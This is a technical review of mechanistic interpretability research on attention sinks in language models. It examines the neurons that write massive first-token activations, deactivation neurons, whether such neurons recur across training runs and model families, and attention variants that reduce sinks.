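Ran-Milo and colleagues intervene on whole layers and don't identify individual neurons. The first feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the massive values in $P_1$ could come from two of them or from several hundred.

Dial came closer to identifying individual neurons, but he points to a different layer. He followed dimension 447 through the model and found that its growth at BOS comes mainly from the feed-forward block in "layer 2", which seems to be the third layer, since he counts from 0. Only a small set of neurons in that block is strongly active at BOS, and he doesn't list them. He notes that the block's output bias pushes dimension 447 in the same direction as the neurons. The block adds this bias at every token whether or not any neuron fires, so removing all the active neurons would leave part of the push.

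The two accounts may be compatible, because the first block could write a moderately large pattern that the third then amplifies. Ran-Milo and colleagues observe that later feed-forward blocks treat the positional vector much as the first does, only more weakly. Their swap can't test whether the third block amplifies the pattern, because it also changes that block's input. Deleting the third block's output at only the first position, and then doing the same for the first block, would show how much of the sink depends on each.

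Skipping every feed-forward block doesn't measure what neurons contribute to the sink either. It removes the neurons that write the massive values, but also all the others, including those that help form the queries and the competing keys at later tokens. Every head then works on vectors unlike any it received in training. The fall to 0.283 combines all these effects, some of which may raise attention to position 1.

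The query bias exerts a constant pull towards the first token, and deactivation neurons like L4.3594 may add to that pull or subtract from it, depending on the text. This is an inference from the four terms and needs testing. The algebra guarantees that the two contributions add up within a head, but it does not determine their relative size.

As a rough estimate, if all heads behaved like the average one, raising attention to the first token from 0.251 to 0.563 would require adding about 1.35 to that token's scaled score. A neuron that added 0.1 would raise attention only from 0.563 to 0.587. Path ablation could detect this increase reliably at thousands of tokens, so the neuron would pass the test for a deactivation neuron even though it hardly affected the head.

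A proper test would take one head in GPT-2 small and a neuron with a high score for it. At each later token, it would measure how much the bias term and the neuron each favour the first token over the average of the others. If the neuron's contribution is sizeable, it modulates the head's constant pull towards the first token if it varies with the text, and is part of that pull if it is nearly constant. The comparison should use attention scores from before the softmax, because the effect of an addition on attention depends on how much attention the head already gives the first token.

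Even the constant pull toward the first token has more than one source. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sink remains and that they haven't identified what else contributes to it. One candidate is the layer norm's contribution to the query, $W_Q\beta$, which remains if one sets $b_Q$ to zero without first merging the two. Another is whatever later tokens have in common. Dial reports cosine similarities above 0.5 between residual vectors at different later positions, and a component that all queries share acts just like a bias. Neurons that are active at nearly every token may well supply some of this shared component.

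### Position neurons as possible carriers

If the sink in GPT-2 depends on the first positional vector, the neurons that convert this vector into massive values must respond to position. Neurons that respond to position exist in OPT, a family of models that also uses learned positional vectors. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which feed-forward neurons are active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. Some fire only within certain ranges of positions, whatever the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, the ranges of ten of these neurons together cover every position.

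They started looking for position neurons after noticing that some neurons fire only at the first few positions, as a sink neuron would. They also left BOS out of a separate analysis of which tokens trigger which neurons, because many neurons activate mostly on BOS.

Their selection rule would nevertheless miss the purest sink neurons. It keeps a neuron if the mutual information between its activity and the position exceeds 0.05. For a neuron that always fires at exactly $k$ of the $T$ positions and nowhere else, this quantity is

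$$I = -\frac{k}{T}\log\frac{k}{T} - \left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\log\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 2{,}048$ and $k = 1$, the result is about 0.004 with natural logarithms and 0.006 with base 2. Position completely determines this neuron's activity, but the neuron is inactive at almost every position, so there is little to predict. It would have to fire at 12 to 18 positions, depending on the base, to pass. A search for sink neurons should instead compare a neuron's activation at position 1 with its activation everywhere else.

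The researchers who found L4.3594 also applied the mutual-information test to GPT-2 and found most of the position neurons in the first three layers. These include both layers where Ran-Milo and colleagues and Dial see the massive values arise. This overlap is only circumstantial evidence, because Voita and colleagues studied when position neurons fire, not how attention changes without them. Nobody seems to have tested whether position neurons carry the signal that creates the sink. One could test this by removing them at position 1 in GPT-2 small and measuring dimensions 138, 378 and 447 together with later attention to that position.

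Position neurons could also act at later tokens. For example, one that fires at every position beyond 500 might turn a head's query towards the first token only in long texts. It would be a deactivation neuron that responds to length instead of content, which is also untested.

### Controls for a claim about one neuron

Removing any neuron that writes a long vector changes what the next normalisation step does, so a fall in attention to the first token means little unless comparable neurons are removed too. For a deactivation neuron, the comparison neurons should come from the same layer and write vectors of similar length at the same tokens. An experiment on the entropy neuron L23.945 in GPT-2 medium compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding the 10% with the largest norms. That exclusion would be wrong here because the comparison needs neurons that write long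 vectors.

If no other neuron in the layer has as large an output as the sink neuron, one can replace the sink neuron's output with a vector of the same length in a random direction. If the sink remains, the length of the output is enough to produce it, and the neuron's particular output weights don't matter. Li and colleagues found that lengthening a token's attention output in Llama 2 did not create a sink, which suggests that direction will usually matter.

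**Near-duplicates.** The researchers who found L4.3594 also counted 105 neurons that respond to BOS, and were surprised to find so many. Normalisation makes near-duplicates hard to detect. Suppose the first token's vector has four entries. Two neurons each add 50 to the same entry, and the other three entries are 1. The kind of normalisation Llama uses gives the following results.

| Neurons removed | Vector before normalisation | Vector after normalisation |
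|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 1, 1, 1) | (2.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
| One | (50, 1, 1, 1) | (2.00, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
| Both | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15) |

The two neurons together produce the whole effect, but removing either one alone leaves the key almost unchanged, so testing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters. To detect this redundancy, one can rank the other neurons by how closely their output weights and activations match the candidate's, then remove them in growing groups. Removing all the near-duplicates while keeping the candidate tests whether it can sustain the sink by itself.

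A neuron might fire at BOS in every text because of the BOS embedding, because of the first positional vector, or because the first token can attend only to itself. Three changes to the input or the attention mask distinguish these causes.

| The neuron responds to | Another token comes first | BOS gets the second position's vector | A middle token can attend only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BOS embedding | Stops firing | Still fires | Does not fire there |
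| The first positional vector | Still fires | Stops firing | Does not fire there |
| Isolation | Still fires | Still fires | Fires there |

The signal responsible can differ between models. The sink follows the positional vector in GPT-2 small and isolation in Llama-2-7B. Owen and colleagues found that massive activations disappear from Gemma-7B and both Gemma 2 models they tested when the text has no BOS token. A neuron may also respond to a combination of these signals, in which case each change would only weaken its response. The second column applies only to models that add positional vectors.

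The norm of the first token's vector is easy to measure, but tests of a sink neuron need to measure attention too, because either can change without the other. Owen and colleagues trained Llama-style models with a billion parameters, replacing their normalisation layers with a function based on the hyperbolic tangent. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47. Attention still concentrated on BOS, though less strongly.

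Dial trained a version of GPT-2 in which a learned vector overwrites the residual stream at BOS after each feed-forward block. The residual stream's values at BOS stayed between −3 and 3, and later tokens still gave BOS substantial attention, so this model has an attention sink without massive values. Comparisons with his ordinary GPT-2 runs are unreliable because those runs became unstable after about 8 billion tokens, perhaps because of an error in his code. The learned vectors still have a few entries much larger than the rest, so after normalisation they can produce much the same key as a massive activation would.

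Removing the query bias weakens the sink in GPT-2 small by changing the queries, not the massive values at the first token. A drop in the norm of a head's output is not enough to identify a deactivation neuron. Attention to the first token must also rise, because the output can also shrink when the value vectors at other tokens are small or cancel each other.

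## Checking whether the neurons recur in other training runs

The evidence on individual deactivation neurons comes from GPT2-medium-a, a single training run. In a run that started from different random weights, the neuron numbered L4.3594 would almost certainly do something else, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Finding counterparts in other runs therefore requires comparing how neurons behave.

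To show that a neuron for controlling attention recurs, one has to show that its effect on attention recurs, but the main comparisons between runs measure when neurons fire. Suppose a neuron in one run fires at closing quotation marks and makes a head attend more to the first token. A second run might have a neuron that fires at the same quotation marks but makes the word "said" more likely and doesn't affect the equivalent head. It might also have a neuron that makes the equivalent head attend more to the first token, but fires at full stops. A comparison of when neurons fire would match the original to the quotation-mark neuron, even though only the full-stop neuron has the same effect on attention.

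### Comparing when neurons fire

Gurnee and colleagues used replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained with five random seeds for each size. They chose models with the same design and training data because a new seed is about the smallest change one can make, and neurons that don't recur after it are unlikely to recur after larger changes.

The researchers ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, through the models. They computed the correlation between the activations of each neuron in model a and each neuron in models b to e. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons' activations rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums instead. For each neuron in model a, the best match in each of the other four models is the neuron with the highest correlation.

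A fairly high best match can arise without a true counterpart. Two runs learn much the same information about a text, and a neuron may correlate with that information wherever it is stored. To estimate this effect, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation. Every unit in the rotated layer is a random mixture of all the layer's neurons, so the information is still there but the individual neurons are gone. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is how much better it matches real neurons than mixtures:

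$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{(r_b - \bar r_b) + (r_c - \bar r_c) + (r_d - \bar r_d) + (r_e - \bar r_e)}{4}$$

Here $r_b$ is the neuron's correlation with its best match among the neurons of model b, $\bar r_b$ is its correlation with its best match among the random mixtures from model b, and the other terms are defined the same way for models c, d and e. For example, a neuron whose best-match correlations average 0.85 and whose baseline correlations average 0.30 has an excess correlation of 0.55.

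Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. By this standard, 1.23% of neurons are universal in GPT2-medium-a, 4.16% in GPT2-small-a and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. (Their count for GPT2-medium-a, 1,253 out of 98,304, gives 1.27% rather than 1.23%.) They note that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and the percentages depend on it.

Two of their other results help in designing a better test. A neuron with a good match in one run usually has one in the others too. The gap in match quality between a neuron's best and worst runs averages 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. A neuron's best match also tends to be at a similar depth to the neuron itself, which narrows the search.

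### What the correlations miss

Deactivation neurons fire at later tokens, so the correlation test could find neurons in other runs with the same triggers. But the paper doesn't report the excess correlation of L4.3594 or of the neurons in the other five pairs. Even a high value would not show that the matching neuron acts on an equivalent head.

The paper does not report finding deactivation neurons in several runs, although it discusses them under the heading "Universal Functional Roles of Neurons". That part of the paper does compare runs for prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a particular set of next words. The comparison used only output weights. In all five medium models, prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, and neurons that suppress words outnumber them near the end.

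The correlations leave out padding, BOS and newline tokens. If a sink neuron fires only at BOS, the correlations capture only its small fluctuations at other tokens, which are unlikely to match those of any neuron in another run.

Simply putting BOS back would not fix this. The texts were 512 tokens long, so if each began with BOS, one token in 512 would be BOS. Take two neurons from different runs, each with activation $h$ at BOS and unrelated fluctuations with standard deviation $s$ around zero elsewhere. Their correlation would be

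$$\rho = \frac{h^2}{h^2 + 512\,s^2}$$

This exceeds 0.5 once $h$ is about 23 times $s$, and it reaches 0.83 when $h$ is 50 times $s$. Almost any two neurons that fire strongly at BOS would therefore match, regardless of what they write to the residual stream there.

The rotated baseline would rise as well. For example, if ten neurons in a layer of 4,096 had an activation of 50 at BOS, and all 4,096 fluctuated elsewhere with a standard deviation of 0.5, most random mixtures would also spike at BOS because each includes some of those ten. The best mixture would have a correlation of about 0.60 with a BOS neuron in another run. That neuron's true counterpart would have a correlation of 0.95, so the excess would be only 0.35. If the ten activations were 500, the baseline would be about 0.99 and the excess 0.01. Excess correlation is therefore the wrong measure for sink neurons even with BOS included,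 because random mixtures reproduce the spike better as it gets stronger.

### The 105 BOS neurons

The exclusion of BOS is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where Gurnee and colleagues give "the 105 BOS neurons we observed" as an example of universal neurons that seem to be duplicates. It is unclear how a test that leaves out BOS could have shown that BOS neurons are universal. The version they published in June 2024 keeps both statements and doesn't explain how they counted the 105 neurons or in which model.

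These neurons may also fire at other tokens, and match neurons in other runs there. Or the count may come from a separate calculation that included BOS. The researchers labelled neurons automatically by measuring how much of the variance in a neuron's activation is explained by whether a token has some property, such as containing a digit. If the property is "is BOS" and the neuron behaves as in the formula above, this fraction is again $h^2/(h^2 + 512\,s^2)$. The labelling would therefore pick out strong BOS neurons easily, but only within one model. The researchers may also have used "universal" loosely. Their released code and data might settle the question. Until someone checks, the count shows that a GPT-2 model can have many neurons that respond to BOS, but not that they recur in other runs.

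The duplicates are puzzling because one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect as several. Gurnee and colleagues list five possible reasons. The neurons might be left over from earlier in training. Dropout, which randomly deletes values during training, might encourage redundancy, though in these models it acts on the layer's output and not on single neurons. Weight decay might favour spreading the effect over several neurons. The duplicates might respond alike to common inputs but respond to different rare ones. Or they might all compute the same thing with different errors, which average out. Gurnee and colleagues prefer the last two explanations, because few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights.

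Averaging out errors makes little sense at BOS, because if every text starts with BOS, the input there is always the same and the errors don't vary. It seems more likely that the neurons agree at BOS but respond to different things elsewhere.

The case for weight decay is also weaker than it looks, because in GPT-2 it does not favour one strong neuron over two weaker ones. When a GPT-2 neuron fires strongly, its output is roughly proportional to the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. A neuron with both lengths equal to 2 has a strength of 4 and a penalty of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. Two neurons with all lengths equal to $\sqrt{2}$ also have a combined strength of 4 and a penalty of 8. A gated neuron multiplies three sets of weights, so dividing its strength between two neurons raises the penalty by about 26%. Weight decay should therefore favour a few strong sink neurons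 in a gated model, which would fit the two found in Llama-2-7B.

The duplicates make it pointless to match each BOS neuron to a single neuron in another run. If two runs each have a hundred neurons that fire at BOS, any neuron in one run's group could be the best match for any neuron in the other's. It would be more useful to test whether the group as a whole makes the first token attract attention in both runs.

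### Counterparts at three points in training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of correlation test to five GPT-2 small models, using 5 million tokens from the Pile. They tested the models at three checkpoints, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The table gives the percentage of neurons that count as universal at three thresholds for the excess correlation.

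| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share by almost four fifths, a much larger change than the one over training. Most of the growth happened before the first checkpoint, so the study can't show when the universal neurons first appeared.

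The 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, because they averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four other models before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 averages 0.45, so it fails under the first method but passes in two of the four comparisons under the second.

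Over 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share was over 90% in layers 10 and 11, the last two, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. This makes it practical to follow a neuron through the later part of a run, since its index stays the same and its behaviour seems to change little.

Nandan and colleagues then set universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing all of them did substantial damage, and removing those in the first layer did more damage than removing those in any other single layer. This may be connected to the sink, because Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first feed-forward block in GPT-2 small produces massive values in the first position's vector. Some of the universal neurons in that layer may well contribute to those values.

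A simpler explanation is that removing the neurons corrupts the model's representation of words throughout the text, which impairs every later layer. This would be expected if GPT-2 small resembles GPT-2 medium, where the most common universal neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. Nandan and colleagues removed the neurons at all tokens and did not measure attention, so their results fit either explanation. Removing the same neurons only at the first position, and then only at later positions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

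For comparison, the paper reports that removing all the non-universal neurons hardly changed the predictions. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small barely needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, or nearly 35,000 of them. That would be a remarkable finding, but the paper doesn't discuss it, so the control group may have been smaller than the wording suggests.

Nandan and colleagues also don't say whether their texts started with BOS or whether the correlations included it. If BOS was absent, the first token was an ordinary word that varied between texts. If it was present and included, the rotated baseline would have hidden strong BOS neurons for the reason given earlier. Either way, the percentages don't show how many sink neurons recur, and one of the universal neurons could be a deactivation neuron whose effect on a head nobody has noticed.

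### When sink neurons might appear

Most evidence on training concerns attention sinks rather than the neurons that produce them. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* studies transformers with one to three layers on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. The model can predict most tokens in this task from the current one but must copy some from further back. Even these small models develop attention sinks, unusually small value vectors at the sink token, and large values in that token's residual stream. Some heads attend mostly to the sink token on one kind of input and contribute to predictions on another.

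The study attributes the growth of these features to mutual reinforcement. Roughly, when a head often attends to the first token as a way of doing nothing, shrinking that token's value helps, and a smaller value makes attending there a better way of doing nothing. If large models learn in the same way, the sink may begin to form before the sink neurons do. A weak sink could form from the keys and queries alone, and training could then strengthen whichever neurons make the first token's key more distinctive. Small random differences early in the run might determine which neurons these are, so every run would have a sink but the number of neurons behind it would vary.

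This is speculation, but saved checkpoints could be used to test it. At each checkpoint, one would run the model on BOS, record what each neuron adds to the residual stream there, and measure average attention to BOS on ordinary text. If attention rises well before any neuron's contribution becomes large, the neurons reinforce an existing sink. The checkpoints would have to start much earlier than 100,000 steps. The Pythia models are suitable because each has more than 150 public checkpoints, many from the beginning of training.

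### Testing whether the job recurs

Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Nandan and colleagues compared what attention-controlling neurons do across training runs. The five GPT-2 medium models would be enough to start checking deactivation neurons, and the first step needs little more than the models' weights.

In each run, one would check that attending to BOS silences the heads, and compute the score $h_n$ for every neuron and every later head. Output weights from different runs can't be compared directly, because each run arranges its residual stream differently. The score avoids this problem because the neuron, the query matrix and the BOS key all come from the same model. Dividing the score by the length of $W_Q^{\top}k_{BOS}$ gives a cosine, which has the same meaning in every run.

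The five models have about 90 million pairs in total. If all neurons wrote in random directions, only about one pair would score more than 5.6 standard deviations above zero. Counting the pairs above this cut-off in each layer of each model, along with those equally far below zero, would show whether the other four runs have any candidates. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of comparison for prediction neurons.

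**Matching the heads.** Testing whether the counterpart of L5.H0 has a deactivation neuron in the other runs is harder, because heads are numbered as arbitrarily as neurons and the counterpart must first be found. Since the models split text into the same tokens, one can give them all the same passages and compare where each head attends. The comparison should leave out the first token (BOS) and rescale the remaining attention to sum to one. Otherwise two unrelated heads would match simply because both attend mostly to BOS, and the test would be partly circular. Tokens where a head gives BOS nearly all of its attention should count for little, because the rescaled remainder is mostly noise there. Induction heads would be a good place to begin, since repeated random text identifies them in any run. Some heads will have no clear counterpart, and the results should include the number of such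 heads.

A high score for the matched head is weak evidence that the neuron recurs if most heads have a high-scoring neuron. If 60% of heads do, then four heads picked at random from the other runs would all have one about 13% of the time. If only 10% do, this would happen once in 10,000 tries. So any claim about matched heads has to include the rate among all heads.

Path ablation would then test the effect of the highest-scoring neurons for the matched heads, using the same tokens in every run. Ablating some neurons with middling scores as well would show whether a neuron's score predicts its effect equally well in each run. Reporting how much each ablation changes the BOS score would prevent neurons with barely measurable effects from being counted as counterparts.

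Neurons might control a head's attention to the first token in every run, but the number of neurons sharing that role could differ. In one run, a single neuron might supply 40% of what the feed-forward blocks add to a head's BOS score at some token, while in another run ten neurons supply 4% each. The head would switch off in much the same way in both runs, but a search for single neurons would find nothing in the second. Adding up the contributions of all earlier neurons and recording the largest neuron's share would reveal this difference.

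Correlating activations again would make sense only after these steps. The correlation would then show whether neurons with a confirmed effect on matched heads also fire at the same words.

Five training runs are too few to establish that a neuron always appears. The run in which researchers first noticed the neuron doesn't count as a test, which leaves four. A neuron that occurred in only 47% of all possible runs would still appear in all four about 5% of the time. Finding the neuron in all four would therefore be good evidence that it isn't a fluke of one seed, but weak evidence that it occurs in nearly every run.

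Sink neurons need a separate version of the test, because the deactivation score treats the BOS key as fixed. In each run, one would rank the neurons by their share of the change in the BOS vector, remove the top one, two, five and so on at the first position only, and measure attention to that position. The massive values may be in different dimensions in each run, so the dimension numbers don't need to match. One would then compare how many neurons have to be removed to halve the attention in each run, and which layers they are in.

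## Checking whether the neurons recur in other model families

One can't match neurons or dimensions across model families by number, because their order is as arbitrary between families as between training runs. Some numbers don't even exist in both models: Llama-2-7B has a neuron 7890, but GPT-2 small has only 3,072 neurons per layer. Different families also split text into different tokens, so one can't simply correlate activations token by token the way the studies of GPT-2 replications did.

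One can still compare the layer where the massive values begin, how few neurons write them, what makes those neurons fire, and the effect of removing those neurons. This works best for sink neurons, since every text has a first token. Deactivation neurons are harder to compare because they fire at particular words and act on particular heads, and nobody seems to have looked for them outside GPT-2 medium.

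One precondition for deactivation neurons also holds in newer model families. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, measured the first token's value vector in several models with ordinary attention and found its length to be close to zero. Setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance. Heads in these models can therefore produce almost no output by attending to the first token, so deactivation neurons could turn heads off this way if these models have them.

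### Sink neurons in four models

Yona and colleagues list sink neurons for four models. Layers count from 0.

| Model | Layer | Neurons | Repeats needed to create a sink | Norms after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 2 | 7003 | 450 | Lower at BOS and repeated tokens |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 | Lower at BOS and repeated tokens |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | 4,000 | Lower at BOS and repeated tokens |
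| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 | Lower at BOS and repeated tokens |

In each model, one or two neurons in the second or third layer write long vectors at the first token, and removing them shortens the token's vector. As with Llama 2, the ablation results are plots of norms without numbers, and they don't show how much attention the first token receives after the neurons are removed.

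Yu and colleagues' search for single critical weights offers a partial check. It leads to neuron 7003 in layer 2 of LLaMA-1-7B and neuron 7310 in layer 1 of Mistral-7B, which are both in the table. In Mistral, as in Llama 2, it leads to only one of the two listed neurons.

The repair for repeated words, which acts on a sink neuron's up-projection at later tokens, also carries over to other models to some extent. Yona and colleagues show two examples in which it stops LLaMA-1 from drifting into unrelated text. The repair lowers LLaMA-1's score by at most 1.8 percentage points on any of five benchmarks, and Mistral's by 0.5 to 1.1 points on each. They do not report this comparison for Llama 3.

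All four models respond to long repetition, but Llama 3 needs about nine times as many repeats as LLaMA-1. That gap may reflect a fairly small difference in attention scores. If the tokens before the repeats have a combined softmax term $r$ times as large as each repeat's, they keep a share $r/(r+n)$ of the attention after $n$ repeats. The number of repeats needed to reach a given share is therefore proportional to $r$, and a ninefold difference in $r$ is a difference of only 2.2 in scaled attention scores. This explanation assumes that the neurons start firing at the same share in both models, which nobody has checked.

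The way attention marks the first token may differ even among these four models, since only Llama 2 showed the first-layer behaviour described earlier. This could be tested without repeating tokens. In Llama 2, the output of a single first-layer head is enough to mark many tokens as first, and the head responsible depends on the token. Yona and colleagues paired different tokens that rely on the same head. For "Sch" followed by "Com", the norms after layer 1 were 18.4 and 16.5, far higher than for other tokens except BOS. These are still under 1% of the norm that massive activations give the first token, so such pairs seem to activate the sink neurons only weakly. Testing Mistral with pairs chosen for its own heads would show whether its neurons also respond to different tokens that share a head.

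The four models are also similar to one another. Three come from Meta, and Mistral has nearly the same design, with rotary position embeddings, gated neurons and the same kind of normalisation. The results are good evidence that sink neurons recur in Llama-style models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, but little evidence about other designs.

### Where the massive values begin

The onset layer is known for more models than the sink neuron is. Sun and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, and Shi and colleagues appear to count layers from 1. Their results are given below with layers counted from 0.

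| Model | Layer of onset | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Phi-3-mini | 1 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 and 4 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | 6 | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Shi and colleagues |
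| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6 | Shi and colleagues |

Onset is early in every model and changes little with size within the Qwen families. A search for sink neurons in Qwen3 should therefore start in layer 6, not layer 1. These neurons would receive a first-token vector that six earlier layers have processed, so what activates them could be more complicated than in Llama 2.

The Llama 3.1 entries are hard to believe. Yona and colleagues find the sink neurons of the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct in layer 1, and the sinks that Peng and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B from layer 2 onwards also suggest an early onset. It would also be odd if instruction tuning had moved the onset by a layer. Shi and colleagues note that in Llama 3.1 and Mistral the norm keeps growing after the layer they identify, so their criterion may identify a later stage of growth in Llama 3.1. Layer 1 seems the better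 guess until someone reruns both measurements on the same model.

### What the Llama-3-8B replication covered

Li and colleagues repeated part of their Llama 2 analysis on Llama-3-8B, in which several query heads share each set of keys and values. The sink again appeared at the same depth as the jump in the first token's norm. The masking and amplification described earlier also turned a middle token into a sink.

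They also compared the two models' effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions a text's vectors occupy. On 20 passages of 1,024 tokens, it fell steeply within the first few layers of both models. This is limited evidence that the neurons recur, because one enormous vector lowers the effective rank regardless of which part of the model produced it.

Li and colleagues did not replicate the super-neuron step in Llama-3-8B. They report no weight norms for individual neurons, no check of when such neurons fire, and no analysis of where they write. They also didn't repeat the analysis of first-token keys. So for Llama 3 they have evidence for the beginning of the causal chain (isolation) and its end (the sink), but not for the steps between. Neurons 198 and 2427 could fill the gap, but the evidence for them comes from the instruction-tuned version and concerns only the norm. Checking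 whether these two neurons have unusually large input weights would take minutes.

### Does GPT-2's different circuit contradict this?

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no single circuit explains attention sinks, because sinks also occur in models that lack parts of GPT-2's circuit. Many architectures have no query bias, and some models have no positional encodings. They also cite Hong and Lee (2025), *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, as evidence that sinks occur in transformers without feed-forward blocks.

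The last case matters most here because a model without feed-forward blocks has no neurons of the relevant kind, so neither sink neurons nor super neurons can be necessary for every attention sink.

Ran-Milo and colleagues didn't test these other models, and each of their examples removes only one ingredient. They claim only that GPT-2's specific set of parameters doesn't carry over, and they allow that other models may have a similar mechanism made of different parts. For example, if every token's vector shares a constant component, the query matrix can turn that component into a constant term that acts like a query bias.

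Comparing the two best-studied models shows how much they share.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Massive values at the first token | Yes | Yes |
| Where they arise | Early feed-forward blocks | Feed-forward block of layer 1 |
| What marks the first token | Its positional vector | Attending only to itself |
| What favours its key | Largely the query bias | The query matrices of some heads |
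| Neurons responsible | Not identified | 7890 and 10411 |

The findings conflict little, since the models differ mainly in how they detect the first token and how queries come to match its key. They contradict Yona and colleagues only if the neurons in that study are taken to explain sinks in all transformers, which the study's evidence doesn't show. It would also be wrong to cite GPT-2 as another case of sink neurons, because nobody has shown that a few neurons write its massive values.

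Qwen2.5 would be a useful intermediate case because it has query biases like GPT-2 and rotary position embeddings like Llama. Setting the biases to zero, and separately removing the neurons that write the massive values, would show whether its attention sink depends more on the biases or on those neurons.

### Training models with less need for a sink

A harder test is to change the attention mechanism, train a model from scratch and see whether the same neurons still form. Li and colleagues did the first part with Llama-style models of 152 million parameters. Their main change, head-wise normalisation, rescales each head's output before it returns to the residual stream:

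$$\hat o_d = \frac{o_d}{\mathrm{RMS}(o_d)} \odot \lambda$$

Here $o_d$ is one head's weighted sum of values at token $d$, RMS is the root mean square of its entries, and $\lambda$ is a set of learned multipliers, one per entry, that all heads share. Every head now produces an output of roughly the same size at every token. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

| | Ordinary attention | Head-wise normalisation |
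|---|---|---|
| Dimension disparity | 82.67 | 33.74 |
| Effective rank | 343.71 | 445.96 |
| Training loss | 2.7483 | 2.7073 |
| Validation loss | 2.7812 | 2.7421 |

Dimension disparity is the largest entry of the first token's vector divided by the average entry, ignoring signs. The modified models also give the first token much less attention. Their validation loss is lower by more than three times the standard deviation between the ordinary runs, which is equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 16.1 to 15.5. The improvement looks real at this size, though Li and colleagues say models with billions of parameters still need testing.

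However, a disparity of 33.74 is still high. A vector of 768 Gaussian random numbers, the same length as the vectors in these models, would have a disparity of about 4. Something still writes outlying values at the first token, possibly a weaker set of sink neurons.

There is also reason to expect such neurons to remain under head-wise normalisation, because it equalises the size of a head's output but not its direction. The evidence from Llama 2 suggests that sink neurons respond to direction. The first token's output is still not mixed with other tokens' values and may still have an unusual direction. The massive values may shrink mainly because they are less useful when a head can no longer make its output small by attending to a token with a small value vector.

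Li and colleagues didn't look at individual neurons in these models. They already have four ordinary and four modified trained models, so they could rank the neurons in all eight by how much each adds at the first token. That would show whether head-wise normalisation removes the sink neurons or only weakens them.

The sigmoid attention described earlier also suppresses the sink, but the model learns more slowly than the ordinary one and ends with a higher validation loss. One drawback is that the size of a head's output grows with the number of tokens it attends to. The four-seed comparison didn't include this variant, so its results are less certain. Since one variant trained better and the other worse, weakening the sink doesn't by itself determine how well a model learns.

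### Gates and learned sinks

Several recent models give their heads a direct way to do nothing. Fu and colleagues show how these designs relate to an ordinary sink. If the first token's value is negligible, the head's output is the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by attention, multiplied by the attention that the first token did not take. They write this multiplier as

$$1 - A_{d1} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(L_d - \frac{q_d\cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

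where $L_d$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scaled scores. Attention to the first token thus acts as a gate on the head, and a deactivation neuron lowers the gate by raising $q_d\cdot k_1$.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed gated attention, which makes the gate explicit, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. In the version that Fu and colleagues describe, each head has a learned vector $w_g$, and the model multiplies the head's output by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_g\cdot x_d)$. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gated attention. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each head instead has a learned sink, an extra number $b$ that enters the softmax like a token's score but has no value vector, so attention to it adds nothing to the output.

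These formulas suggest what the counterpart of a deactivation neuron would look like in each design.

| Design | Multiplier on the head's output | How a neuron could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(L_d - q_d\cdot k_1/\sqrt{d_h})$ | Turn the query towards the first token's key |
| Learned sink | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(L_d - b)$, with the first token included in $L_d$ | Lower the scores of all tokens |
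| Gated attention | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_g\cdot x_d)$ | Write against $w_g$ |

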